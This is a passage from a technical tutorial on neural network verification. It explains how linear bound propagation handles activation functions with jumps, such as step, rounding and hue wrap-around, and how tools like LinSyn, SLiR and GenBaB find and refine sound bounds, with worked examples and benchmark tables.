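A neuron in layer k + 1 is a weighted sum of such σ(z) plus a constant. Backward substitution replaces each σ(z) with whichever of its two lines makes the sum smaller, so it cannot raise the value at this x. The same is true of the substitution at each earlier layer, and the last one gives a lower bound of the form w·x + c.

The lines depend only on the ranges, so the same w and c work for every x in the set. The neuron's value is thus never below the minimum of w·x + c over the set, which the verifier uses as l. The upper end u follows the same way. The margin f is one more neuron, so its lower bound is valid too.

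This argument doesn't require σ to be continuous or differentiable. Both properties concern how the value of σ at a point relates to its values nearby, but each inequality in the proof compares numbers at one fixed input. The last step minimises w·x + c, which is affine whatever σ is.

Bound propagation does not need derivatives, although it resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes them for training. Both work backwards through the network, but, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* points out, bound propagation passes linear bounds from node to node instead of derivatives. The tutorial's definition of a linear relaxation requires the inequalities to hold at every point of a box but does not require the function to be continuous.

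Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) rely on the same fact in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. Their method replaces a smooth activation function with an envelope of straight segments, and neighbouring segments may not meet. They note that these jumps do not affect correctness, since the envelope only has to lie on the correct side of the function at each point.

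One network can also mix different activation functions. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the lines for each neuron can be chosen independently of the others, so a step function in one neuron doesn't restrict the lines chosen for the ReLUs around it.

### What the function does need

A function σ has linear bounds on a finite interval [l, u] exactly when it is bounded there. If σ lies between two lines on [l, u], it is bounded because both lines are bounded on that interval. Conversely, if σ stays between two numbers m and M, the horizontal lines at m and M are linear bounds.

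The reciprocal 1/x shows the difference between this condition and continuity. On the range [1, 4],

1 − x/4 ≤ 1/x ≤ 1.25 − x/4.

The function 1/x is continuous wherever it is defined, but no line lies above it on [−1, 1], because it grows without limit as x approaches zero from the right. The square root satisfies x ≤ √x ≤ x + 1/4 on [0, 1], so lines bound it on both sides even though its slope at zero is infinite.

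The function has to be bounded on the range the verifier computes for its input, which may be wider than the set of values that occur. Suppose a network divides by a quantity that always lies between 0.5 and 2, but loose bounds in earlier layers give the range [−0.1, 2.4]. The verifier then has no linear bounds for the division, even though no input leads to a division by zero. It has to narrow the range first, for example by splitting the input set.

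The bounds also have to hold at every point of the range. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) includes this in its definition of soundness. Its tool finds lines automatically by deriving candidates from samples and then checking them with a solver. Samples alone could miss a single point where a function jumps.

A small encoding error at a flat part of a function can be just as harmful. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a way to encode any monotonically increasing function f for a constraint solver. The user picks points c₁ < c₂ < … on the input axis, and for an input above c₁ and up to c₂, the output must be greater than f(c₁) and at most f(c₂). This is correct for the sigmoid, the book's main example, which rises everywhere. But if f is zero at both points, the constraint requires an output greater than 0 and at most 0, which is impossible. The solver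 then finds no possible run of the network in that region and accepts any property there as proved. Changing "greater than f(c₁)" to "at least f(c₁)" fixes the encoding. The book's interval rule maps [l, u] to [f(l), f(u)], including both ends, and is sound for increasing functions with jumps or flat parts.

### Linear bounds for a step and for rounding

The simplest function with a jump is the unit step H(x), which is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0. If l ≥ 0 or u < 0, H is constant on the range [l, u] and needs no approximation. The jump is in the interior of the range when l < 0 < u.

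An upper line has to be at least 0 at l and at least 1 from zero onwards. The useful lines all pass through the point (0, 1), so they have the form 1 + mx. To stay at or above 1 on the right, m must not be negative, and to stay at or above 0 at l, it must be at most 1/|l|. The two extreme cases are

1 and 1 + x/|l|.

A lower line has to be at most 0 for every negative x in the range. A line has no jumps, so it is also at most 0 at x = 0. It has to be at most 1 at u. The useful lower lines are mx with m between 0 and 1/u, and the extreme cases are

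0 and x/u.

To choose among them, a verifier can minimise the area between the two lines, as CROWN and DeepPoly do for the ReLU. The area between two lines is the width of the range times their distance at its midpoint. For l = −1 and u = 3, the midpoint is 1 and the width is 4:

| Upper line | Lower line | Distance at x = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 + x | x/3 | 5/3 | 6.67 |
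| 1 + x | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The upper line 1 and the lower line x/3 give the smallest area. In general, the upper line 1 and the lower line x/u are best when u > |l|, while the upper line 1 + x/|l| and the lower line 0 are best when u < |l|. When the range is symmetric around zero, every pairing has the same area, so the rule doesn't determine which to use.

Relaxing an exact encoding gives the same four lines. A mixed-integer solver can represent the step with a variable d that must be 0 or 1, the output y = d, and the constraints z ≤ u·d and z ≥ l(1 − d). Setting d = 1 forces z ≥ 0, and d = 0 forces z ≤ 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become y ≥ z/u and y ≤ 1 + z/|l|, together with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

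Rounding to the nearest whole number is a staircase of such steps, with a jump of 1 at every half. The result never differs from x by more than a half, so

x − 1/2 ≤ round(x) ≤ x + 1/2

holds on every range, whichever way the software rounds a tie. If the range contains only one jump, the four lines for the unit step apply after a shift and are usually tighter. Rounding to multiples of s instead of whole numbers gives the lines x − s/2 and x + s/2. For eight-bit pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, s is 1/255 and the lines are about 0.004 apart, so rounding an image adds little looseness at the input.

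### The price of a jump

If σ jumps at a point inside the range, the upper and lower lines are at least the height of the jump apart there, however narrow the range is. Let p be a point where σ jumps up, so that σ(x) approaches A as x approaches p from the left and B as x approaches p from the right. The upper line lies on or above σ to the right of p, and since the line has no jumps, its value at p is at least B. The lower line lies on or below σ to the left of p, so its value at p is at most A. The lines are therefore at least B − A apart at p. For a downward jump, the argument is the same with left and right exchanged.

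For a continuous function the opposite holds. On a narrow enough range, its values differ by as little as one likes, and horizontal lines at the minimum and maximum already lie that close together. The following table gives the distance between these horizontal lines for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x), for the same sigmoid made 100 times steeper by replacing x with 100x, and for the unit step:

| Range | Sigmoid | Steep sigmoid | Unit step |
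|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.245 | 1.000 | 1 |
| [−0.05, 0.05] | 0.025 | 0.987 | 1 |
| [−0.005, 0.005] | 0.0025 | 0.245 | 1 |

Sloping lines would give a smaller gap for both sigmoids, but no pair of lines brings the gap below 1 for the step. The steep sigmoid behaves almost like a step until the range is very narrow. Continuity guarantees that splitting the range eventually closes the gap, but steeper functions need more pieces.

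A verifier can remove the gap at a jump only by cutting exactly there. The function

f(x) = H(2x) − H(x) + 0.5

equals 0.5 for every x, because both steps switch on at zero. In any range with zero in its interior, the lower line for H(2x) is at most 0 at x = 0, and the upper line for H(x) is at least 1. The verifier's bound is therefore at most 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the property f > 0 remains unproved.

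Many verifiers split a range by repeatedly halving it. On [−1, 3], the first cut is at 1 and the next, in the left half, is at 0, after which both steps are constant on each piece. On [−1, 2], halving never cuts at 0, because 0 lies one third of the way along and halving only reaches fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The pieces get smaller, but one always contains the jump in its interior, and the verifier cannot prove the property on that piece.

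The tutorial's splitting rule includes the midpoint in both halves, which causes a problem for the unit step even when the split is at its jump, z = 0. A ReLU doesn't have this problem because both of its formulas give 0 at zero. The unit step equals 1 at zero, so it is not constant on the closed range [−1, 0]. The verifier has to assign zero to the right-hand piece only, and then it can use the constant 0 for z < 0 on the left.

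Splitting on the neuron avoids the search for the right place to cut, because the verifier can treat z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, whatever inputs lead to them. The Lagrange multipliers that *Beta-CROWN* uses to enforce such cases still apply, because they involve only the sign of z. But the verifier has to know where the jump is. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier work on branch and bound dealt with piecewise linear networks, especially ReLU networks, where zero is the only sensible place to cut. For other functions, their method, GenBaB, chooses the cut that minimises the total area between the bounding lines on the two sides. This and a new rule for selecting neurons raised the share of properties verified on a small network with sine activations from 4% to 60%.

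For a step, area is a misleading measure of progress. On [−1, 3], with the best lines on each piece, it changes as follows:

| Cut | Total area | Distance between the lines at the jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 1 |
| At 1 (the midpoint) | 2 | 1 |
| At 0.1 | 0.605 | 1 |
| At 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area shrinks as the cut approaches the jump, partly because the piece that contains the jump gets narrower. The distance between the lines stays at 1 until the cut falls exactly on the jump. Minimising the area finds the correct cut if the search tries that exact point. A search over a grid that omits it would choose a nearby point and leave the distance at 1.

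### The jump on the colour wheel

The jump in the hue layer comes only from the way the formula numbers the colours. Mohapatra and colleagues set the new hue to h′ = (h + e) mod 6, where h is the original hue and e is the shift. The "mod 6" subtracts 6 whenever the sum passes 6, which keeps h′ between 0 and 6, the range where their ReLU formulas hold.

If a pixel has hue 5.8, a slightly pinkish red, and the shift ranges from 0 to 0.4, then t = h + e runs from 5.8 to 6.2, and h′ rises from 5.8 to 6, drops to 0, and rises to 0.2. If the verifier treats "mod 6" as an activation function with its own bounds, the tightest interval that contains all these values is [0, 6], the entire colour wheel. The factor φ_G, which determines how much green the pixel gets, takes every value from 0 to 1 over that interval.

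The true factor is 0 up to t = 6 and then rises to 0.2. The colour changes smoothly from a pinkish red to a slightly orange red. A verifier that bounds the jump separately also has to allow for green and blue, so it can rarely prove that the prediction stays the same.

The verifier could cut the range of shifts at e = 0.2, where this pixel's hue jumps. But a pixel with hue 5.9 jumps at e = 0.1, and one with hue 5.75 jumps at e = 0.25. Each starting hue jumps at a different shift, so a colourful photograph could need hundreds of cuts.

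A better solution is to remove the "mod 6" step and continue the formulas beyond 6. For green, the continuation adds one term:

φ_G(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 3) + ReLU(t − 4) + ReLU(t − 6).

This is correct up to t = 7, where green reaches its maximum and another term is needed to stop the rise. The red and blue formulas already give the right values between 6 and 7. For t between 5.8 and 6.2, the first four terms are stable and sum to zero, leaving only ReLU(t − 6). Its linear bounds are 0 and (t − 5.8)/2, so the verifier obtains [0, 0.2], which is the true range.

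The extra term is necessary for soundness. If a programmer deleted "mod 6" and kept the original formulas, φ_G would stay at 0 for t = 6.2, so the certificate would not cover the orange reds.

The extension works because the complete function from shift to colour is continuous, even though one intermediate step is not. Bounding operations separately also loses precision when every step is continuous. Paulsen and Wang illustrate this with the swish activation function, x/(1 + e^−x), on the range [−1.5, 5.5]. The library auto_LiRPA, which computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN, treats swish as x times a sigmoid and gets the linear lower bound −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5 this bound is −1.32, while the function's value is 5.48. The bound is loose because bounding the factors separately partly discards the information that both come from the same x. Splitting the range steadily reduces this loss for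 swish, but for hue the loss persists on every piece that contains the jump.

### Which verifiers accept a jump

Mohapatra and colleagues cite five earlier methods to support their claim, but one of them, Fast-Lin, does not fit it. Fast-Lin was designed for ReLU networks, as the title of its paper states, and is limited to them because it has no formulas for other activation functions. Its requirement that both lines have the same slope would not rule out a step, since mx and 1 + mx are valid bounds whenever m is between 0 and the smaller of 1/u and 1/|l|. For their own experiments, Mohapatra and colleagues chose CROWN and CNN-Cert, partly because these support general activation functions.

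Even a general tool accepts only functions whose bounds somebody has programmed. *Certified but Private* (2026), which constructs cryptographic proofs that a certificate is correct, treats the choice of lines in CROWN as a separate routine. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, the verifier can handle any nonlinear operation with linear bounds that can be computed efficiently. The tutorial's partial list of supported operations includes ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, division and the trigonometric functions, but not step, rounding or "mod". A user who needs one of these may have to add the bounding lines from the previous subsections.

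Exact solvers for piecewise linear networks need the activation function to be piecewise linear, but not continuous. In Albarghouthi's encoding, each piece of a function is a rule of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output equals this linear expression", and neighbouring pieces need not meet. Two rules encode the unit step exactly, whereas the smooth sigmoid can only be approximated. Mixed-integer solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as z < 0, so the encoding given earlier allows both outputs at z = 0. This is sound, but it may produce a counterexample that the real network would not show.

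Some methods depend on smoothness. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) bounds functions by a Taylor polynomial and an estimate of the remainder. The estimate is valid only for twice continuously differentiable functions, which excludes even the ReLU, so the method uses CROWN for functions that are less smooth.

Other methods need a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's value can change per unit of input. A step has none. Between −0.001 and 0.001 it rises by 1, which is 500 per unit, and closer points give larger ratios without end. A made-up constant can lead to a false bound. Suppose a function is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, and a user states that its Lipschitz constant is 1. From the values 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, the method would conclude that the function never exceeds 0.5 between them. Kern and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant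 to compute their envelopes when no exact formula is available, so this part of their method does not extend to steps. (Lipschitz constants return later in connection with rotated images.)

Most verifiers also search for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN begins with projected gradient descent, which follows the derivative of the margin towards lower values and moves back into the allowed set after each step. The derivative of a unit step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so paths through such a neuron give the search no direction. A failed search cannot cause a false proof, but it can leave a property undecided when a counterexample exists. With one or two semantic parameters, trying a grid of values is a practical substitute because it needs no derivatives.

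| Method | Requirement on the activation function | ReLU | tanh | Unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear bound propagation | two valid lines on each range | yes | yes | yes |
| Fast-Lin | ReLU only | yes | no | no |
| Exact piecewise linear solvers | finitely many linear pieces | yes | no | yes |
| Taylor bounds | twice continuously differentiable | no | yes | no |
| Lipschitz-based bounds | a finite Lipschitz constant | yes | yes | no |
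| Gradient-based search for counterexamples | a derivative that indicates a direction | yes | yes | no |

### Why slopes can still be optimised

α-CROWN also uses gradients, yet it works with a step. It differentiates the final bound with respect to the slopes of the lines, and never differentiates the activation function with respect to its input.

For an example, take one step neuron and a linear term:

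f(x) = H(x) − x/6 + 0.05, for x in [−1, 3].

The values of f stay above 0.05 and come arbitrarily close to it just left of zero. Replacing H(x) by its lower line mx, with m between 0 and 1/3, gives

f(x) ≥ (m − 1/6)x + 0.05.

With m = 1/3, the slope that minimises the area, the minimum is −0.117, at x = −1. With m = 0, it is −0.45, at x = 3. For each unit increase in m, the bound rises by 3 below m = 1/6 and falls by 1 above it. Gradient ascent therefore moves towards m = 1/6, where the bound is 0.05 and proves the property.

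Kern and colleagues give a general reason why such a search stays sound whatever slope m the optimiser chooses. The verifier shifts the line mx by the minimum of σ(x) − mx over the range to get a valid lower bound, and by the maximum to get a valid upper bound. At a jump, σ(x) − mx may approach its minimum or maximum without reaching it, and the verifier then has to use the limiting value. If σ is made of straight pieces, the verifier only needs to evaluate σ(x) − mx at both ends of every piece, including both sides of each jump, as Kern and colleagues do for their own envelopes.

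They also show that slopes outside a certain range are never useful. They get this range from the convex hull of the function's graph, which is the smallest convex shape containing the graph. For the unit step, the hull gives the limits derived above, 0 to 1/u for the lower line and 0 to 1/|l| for the upper one. In their experiments with smooth functions, the optimisation became unstable without this restriction.

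A jump makes the search less effective in one respect. Suppose that α-CROWN, by adjusting slopes in earlier layers, raises the lower end l of a step neuron's range from −0.5 to −0.01. The possible lower lines, from 0 to x/u, do not depend on l, so if u stays the same, this increase does not improve the neuron's contribution to a bound that uses the lower line. When l reaches 0, the neuron becomes constant and its lower line jumps to 1. Until then, the gradient does not show that raising l further would help.

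## How are sound linear bounds found for a new activation function?

Any function that is bounded on a range has linear bounds there, such as the horizontal lines at its minimum and maximum. But these lines discard the dependence on the input that makes linear bound propagation better than intervals. Experts derived better lines by hand for the most common functions, while network designers kept introducing new functions, such as swish, which multiplies x by its sigmoid, and GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU appears in GPT models and in many image classifiers.

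### Chords and tangents

A convex function curves upwards, so the chord between two of its points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. For a concave function, the chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it. These lines are enough to bound the exponential function and simple variants of the ReLU. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) derives bounds of this kind for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. The upper line is the chord from (l, γl) to (u, u), and the lower lines are γz and z.

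The sigmoid, tanh and arctan are S-shaped, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, so CROWN treats three cases separately. If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If l ≥ 0, the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line. In both cases CROWN draws the tangent at the midpoint of the range. The area under a line over the range depends only on the line's height at the midpoint, and this tangent touches the curve there, so no other valid line on that side of the curve leaves a smaller area between itself and the curve.

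When the range crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and touches the curve again at some point d > 0. This requires

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l),

where σ′(d) is the slope of the curve at d. For the sigmoid this equation has no simple solution, so the verifier finds d by binary search. It draws the tangent at a trial point and compares its height at l with σ(l). For the range [−1, 3.5], σ(−1) is 0.269, and the search begins as follows:

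| Trial point d | Height of the tangent at −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.505 | valid but too high, so reduce d |
| 0.875 | 0.316 | valid but too high, so reduce d |
| 0.4375 | 0.265 | below the sigmoid, so increase d |

The search converges to d = 0.488, which gives the upper line 0.236z + 0.505. It always stops with a small interval that contains d. The verifier has to use the right-hand end because the tangent at the left-hand end is slightly below the activation function at −1, which would make the bound unsound.

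The lower line comes from the mirror-image construction, which draws a line from the right end of the curve to a tangent point left of zero. Here that point would be near −1.4, outside the range. The chord, 0.156z + 0.425, therefore lies below the curve on the whole range and can serve as the lower line.

### Why the closest line may not be the best

In this example, the tangent at any point between 0.488 and 3.5 is a valid upper line, so a verifier needs a rule for choosing one. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules of three verifiers on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 of them, and DeepCert (unrelated to Paterson and colleagues' tool of the same name) on the other seven. Their average radii never differed by more than 3%.

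To explain why, they use a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two sigmoid neurons, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The lines that fit the sigmoid most closely give a lower bound of −0.079 on the margin, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. Tangents at the two ends of the range are much further from the curve, yet they give a bound of 0.177. The best combination of lines gives 0.307.

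The margin 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) reproduces these three values to within 0.02 and makes the reason visible. Both neurons have the range [−2, 2]. The first has a much larger weight, so the lower bound is smallest where x₁ + x₂ = −2. This forces both inputs to −1, so the second neuron receives 0. The bound therefore depends only on the height of the first neuron's lower line at −2 and the height of the second neuron's upper line at 0:

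| Choice of lines | First neuron, lower line at −2 | Second neuron, upper line at 0 | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fit for both | 0.0646 | 0.5273 | −0.075 |
| End tangents for both | 0.1192 | 0.6708 | 0.164 |
| End tangent for the first, closest fit for the second | 0.1192 | 0.5273 | 0.307 |

The true minimum is 0.334. A line can be loose over most of the range without weakening the result if it is accurate at the input where the margin's bound is smallest.

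Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a set of lines network-wise tightest if no other set gives a better bound on any output. Finding such a set is a non-convex optimisation problem when a network has two or more hidden layers. They prove that tangents at the ends are optimal in the special case where all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's weights in the first layer have the same sign. Every neuron then reaches its lowest value at the same input, where the end tangents are exact.

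The tool NeWise uses these lines. On 22 sigmoid networks that meet the condition, its average certified radius was 2% to 61% larger than the best competing rule's. But the condition restricts what a network can learn, and the CIFAR-10 networks in these tests classified only about 40% of images correctly. Among networks with ordinary weights, NeWise did better on all 11 convolutional ones and worse on all nine fully connected ones, where its radius was 7% to 12% smaller than VeriNet's.

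α-CROWN avoids the need for a fixed rule by searching for the lines that improve the final bound. For an S-shaped function, it can move the tangent point by gradient ascent, just as it adjusts the lower slope of a ReLU. In tests by Kern and colleagues on networks with six layers of 500 neurons, this raised the number of certified images from 27 to 33 for sigmoid and from 10 to 20 for tanh.

### Fitting a line and having a solver check it

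The chord-and-tangent method requires knowing where a function is convex or concave. LinSyn, a tool by Paulsen and Wang, needs only the function's definition and the input range. The example below uses LinSyn to find an upper line for the sigmoid on the same range as before, [−1, 3.5].

It first evaluates the function at evenly spaced points, in this case −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. A linear program then finds the line with the smallest area under it that is not below any of the samples. This gives 0.204z + 0.511, which passes through the second and third samples. (Paulsen and Wang print a slope of 0.104 and an intercept of 0.649, but that line is below two of the samples.)

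The candidate line is not yet a valid upper bound, because the sigmoid rises above it between the samples. LinSyn uses L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimiser, to estimate the largest violation. In this example, the estimate is 0.016, at z = 0.91. LinSyn then raises the line by this amount plus a safety margin of just over one millionth.

A local optimiser may miss the worst point, so LinSyn then passes the shifted line to dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions. dReal searches for a point where the line is below the curve or less than δ above it, with δ set to 10⁻⁷. It divides the range into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to rule out such a point in each. If it succeeds on every piece, the line is proved to be an upper bound. Otherwise LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and calls dReal again.

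The resulting line is about 0.204z + 0.527. At the midpoint, 1.25, its height is 0.782. The tangent from the left end has a height of 0.799 there, and the midpoint tangent has the lowest possible height, 0.777. With more samples, LinSyn's line would approach the midpoint tangent. Soundness depends only on dReal's check, so poor samples or an optimiser failure can make the line looser or the process slower, but can't cause an invalid bound to be accepted.

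LinSyn needs neither a differentiable function nor a Lipschitz constant. The fitting step only evaluates the function, and the optimiser can estimate derivatives from nearby values if the user doesn't supply them. Paulsen and Wang's tests included hard tanh, which has two corners. If the function uses an operation that dReal doesn't support, the user has to write a rule that maps an input interval to an interval containing all of the operation's outputs.

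With such a rule, LinSyn could also find valid lines for a function with jumps, but perhaps very slowly. If the optimiser missed a violation of 0.1 next to a jump, correcting it in steps of one millionth would take 100,000 solver calls.

### Automatic bounds compared with hand-made ones

Paulsen and Wang built LinSyn into auto_LiRPA and compared it with that library's own method, which breaks a function into simpler operations and bounds each one. They used image classifiers under L_∞ noise of 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10, and LSTMs that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements. The table also includes log-log, the S-shaped function 1 − e^(−e^x).

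| Network and activation | Certified by auto_LiRPA | Certified with LinSyn | Time, auto_LiRPA | Time, LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 24% | 38 s | 867 s |
| CIFAR-10, swish | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| CIFAR-10, log-log | 59% | 69% | 98 s | 717 s |
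| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 16% | 82% | 1,072 s | 2,859 s |

Among the image classifiers, the gain is largest for GELU and swish, where separate bounds lose precision for the reason given in the previous section. LinSyn took 53 times as long for swish on MNIST, although Paulsen and Wang describe the running times as comparable.

None of these baselines is a hand-made bound for the image classifiers' activation functions. Such a comparison is possible for the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh, because the verifier POPQORN has bounds designed for exactly that network. It certified 93% of inputs in 1,517 seconds, compared with 90% in 1,074 seconds for LinSyn. For GELU, Shi and colleagues later added hand-derived bounds to α,β-CROWN, and Kern and colleagues included them in a comparison on 100 MNIST images per network:

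| Method | GELU | Swish | Log-log | Mish | LiSHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | 23 | – | – |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | 24 | – | – |
| α-CROWN, initial lines | 64 | 34 | – | 0 | 0 |
| α-CROWN, optimised lines | 70 | 47 | – | 6 | 9 |
| SLiR, initial lines | 72 | 76 | 23 | 63 | 81 |
| SLiR, optimised lines | 75 | 76 | 32 | 66 | 86 |
| No counterexample found | 92 | 86 | 85 | 92 | 95 |

LiSHT is x·tanh(x), and Mish is x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). LinSyn's lines for GELU certified more images than the hand-made ones, even after α-CROWN had optimised the hand-made lines. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) also computes a single pair of lines, but its lines are close to the best possible for each neuron. SOL certified at most one more image than LinSyn on any of these networks, so fitting individual neurons more precisely gains little.

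Optimising the lines for the whole network can still help, as the log-log column shows, but it is hard to combine with LinSyn because dReal's proof applies to only one line, and every change of slope would require a new proof. SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, avoids this with the shifting described in the previous section, which gives a valid line for any slope m.

The offset of the upper line is the maximum of σ(z) − mz over the range. For a smooth function, this maximum lies at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has slope m. If there is a formula for the points with slope m, SLiR evaluates σ(z) − mz at those points and at the ends of the range, then takes the largest value. Such a formula exists for sigmoid and tanh but not for GELU or swish.

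For these functions, SLiR needs a Lipschitz constant L. Suppose two neighbouring sample points are a distance w apart and the function has the values p and q there. The function can fall by at most L per unit of distance from either point, so between them it is never below (p + q)/2 − Lw/2. With p = 0.4, q = 0.5, w = 0.1 and L = 1, this lower bound is 0.4. SLiR adds a sample where the lower bound is lowest and repeats until the bound is close to the function. It does this once to build the envelope of straight segments described in the previous section, which it reuses for every slope it tries.

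Preparing the envelope takes time. On the swish network, SLiR took 567 seconds to compute its initial lines, while α-CROWN took 9.8 seconds. But adding a function to SLiR takes much less programming. For the functions that both tools support, the bounds take up 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks require automatic methods because they learn their activation functions during training, so nobody can derive bounds for these functions in advance. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh et al., 2026) replaces each function with straight pieces plus a bounded error and passes the result to an SMT or mixed-integer solver. More pieces reduce the error but make the problem harder to solve, so the method uses dynamic programming to decide where the pieces are most useful. On networks with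 20 to 22,000 parameters, this gave consistently narrower output ranges than evenly distributed pieces, in roughly the same total time.

### Planes for functions of several inputs

Some operations combine two or more varying quantities. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which multiply one value by the sigmoid of another, and transformers multiply many pairs of computed values. For a function of two inputs, the verifier needs one plane below the function and one above it, and the rest of bound propagation works as before.

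For a product xy, with x between x₁ and x₂ and y between y₁ and y₂, the planes follow from simple inequalities. Both x − x₁ and y − y₁ are at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁.

In the same way, (x₂ − x)(y₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives a second lower plane, xy ≥ y₂x + x₂y − x₂y₂. The products (x − x₁)(y₂ − y) and (x₂ − x)(y − y₁) give two upper planes. If x is between 0 and 2 and y is between 1 and 3, then at the centre xy equals 2, both lower planes equal 1, and both upper planes equal 3.

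The two lower planes enclose the same volume, so they are equally tight for the neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the two, with weights α and 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. Any such average is also a valid lower plane, so α-CROWN can search for the α that gives the best final bound.

LinSyn also handles functions of several inputs by sampling points over a box and fitting a plane instead of a line. This did not improve results on the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh. A gate such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) multiplies functions of two separate variables, so bounding each factor separately loses little precision.

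Transformers also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Its i-th output is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ). A verifier can bound the exponentials, the sum and the division in turn. The score zᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but dividing through by e^(zᵢ) gives

1/(1 + Σ e^(zⱼ − zᵢ)), with the sum over all j other than i,

which removes the repetition.

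The linear lower bound on the denominator can fall below zero, and the reciprocal has no linear bounds on a range that contains zero. Before bounding the division, the verifier therefore has to compute a lower limit by interval arithmetic as well and keep the larger of the two. Suppose there are three scores and both differences zⱼ − zᵢ lie between −2 and 2. The tangent to eᵗ at t = 0 is 1 + t, which falls to −1 at t = −2. If both differences equal −2, the linear bound on the denominator is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while interval arithmetic gives 1 + 2e⁻² ≈ 1.27.

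### Which neuron to split, and where

When the lines and planes are too loose, branch and bound can narrow the ranges they cover. For the product above, the gap between the lower and upper planes at the centre is half the width of x's range times the width of y's range, so halving either range halves the gap.

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, has to choose a neuron and a cutting point. Before verification, it applies the minimum-area rule from the previous section to many possible ranges [l, u] for each kind of operation in the network and stores the resulting cutting points in a table. During verification, it uses the entry for the nearest stored range, or cuts in the middle if the table has no usable entry. If a neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their areas. The table is built once per network, which takes between 49 seconds (sigmoid) and about 13 minutes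 (LSTM). An inaccurate entry cannot make the proof unsound, because the two parts always cover the whole range.

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would raise the final bound, because computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long. A split directly changes only the lines of the operations that the neuron feeds, so GenBaB recomputes the substitution from those operations back to the neuron z, which gives an expression of the form A·z + c. It then replaces z with the linear bounds in terms of the network's input that it stored during the first pass, and minimises over the input set. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the term A·z instead, which makes the estimate less accurate.

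Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with noise of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and those with a known counterexample, so the counts refer to up to 100 difficult images per network:

| Network | No splitting | Older rule, cut in the middle | GenBaB's choice of neuron | With prepared cutting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
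| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

On the sine networks, nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing the right neuron, and the cutting point adds little. On the larger GELU network, GenBaB did no better than the simple version.

The results for multiplication are modest. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, splitting raised the number of certified images from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. On two vision transformers, splitting only the ReLUs raised the number from 1 to 47 and from 11 to 63. Splitting products, divisions and exponentials as well certified two more images on each, for totals of 49 and 65.

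In the power-flow benchmark, a network takes the power demands on an electricity grid and outputs a plan for how much each plant should produce. The verifier checks whether the plan meets physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. One of the 23 properties has a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without splitting, and 21 when it split only ReLUs and used GenBaB's rule to choose which ones. GenBaB proved all 22.

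### Adding an operation to auto_LiRPA

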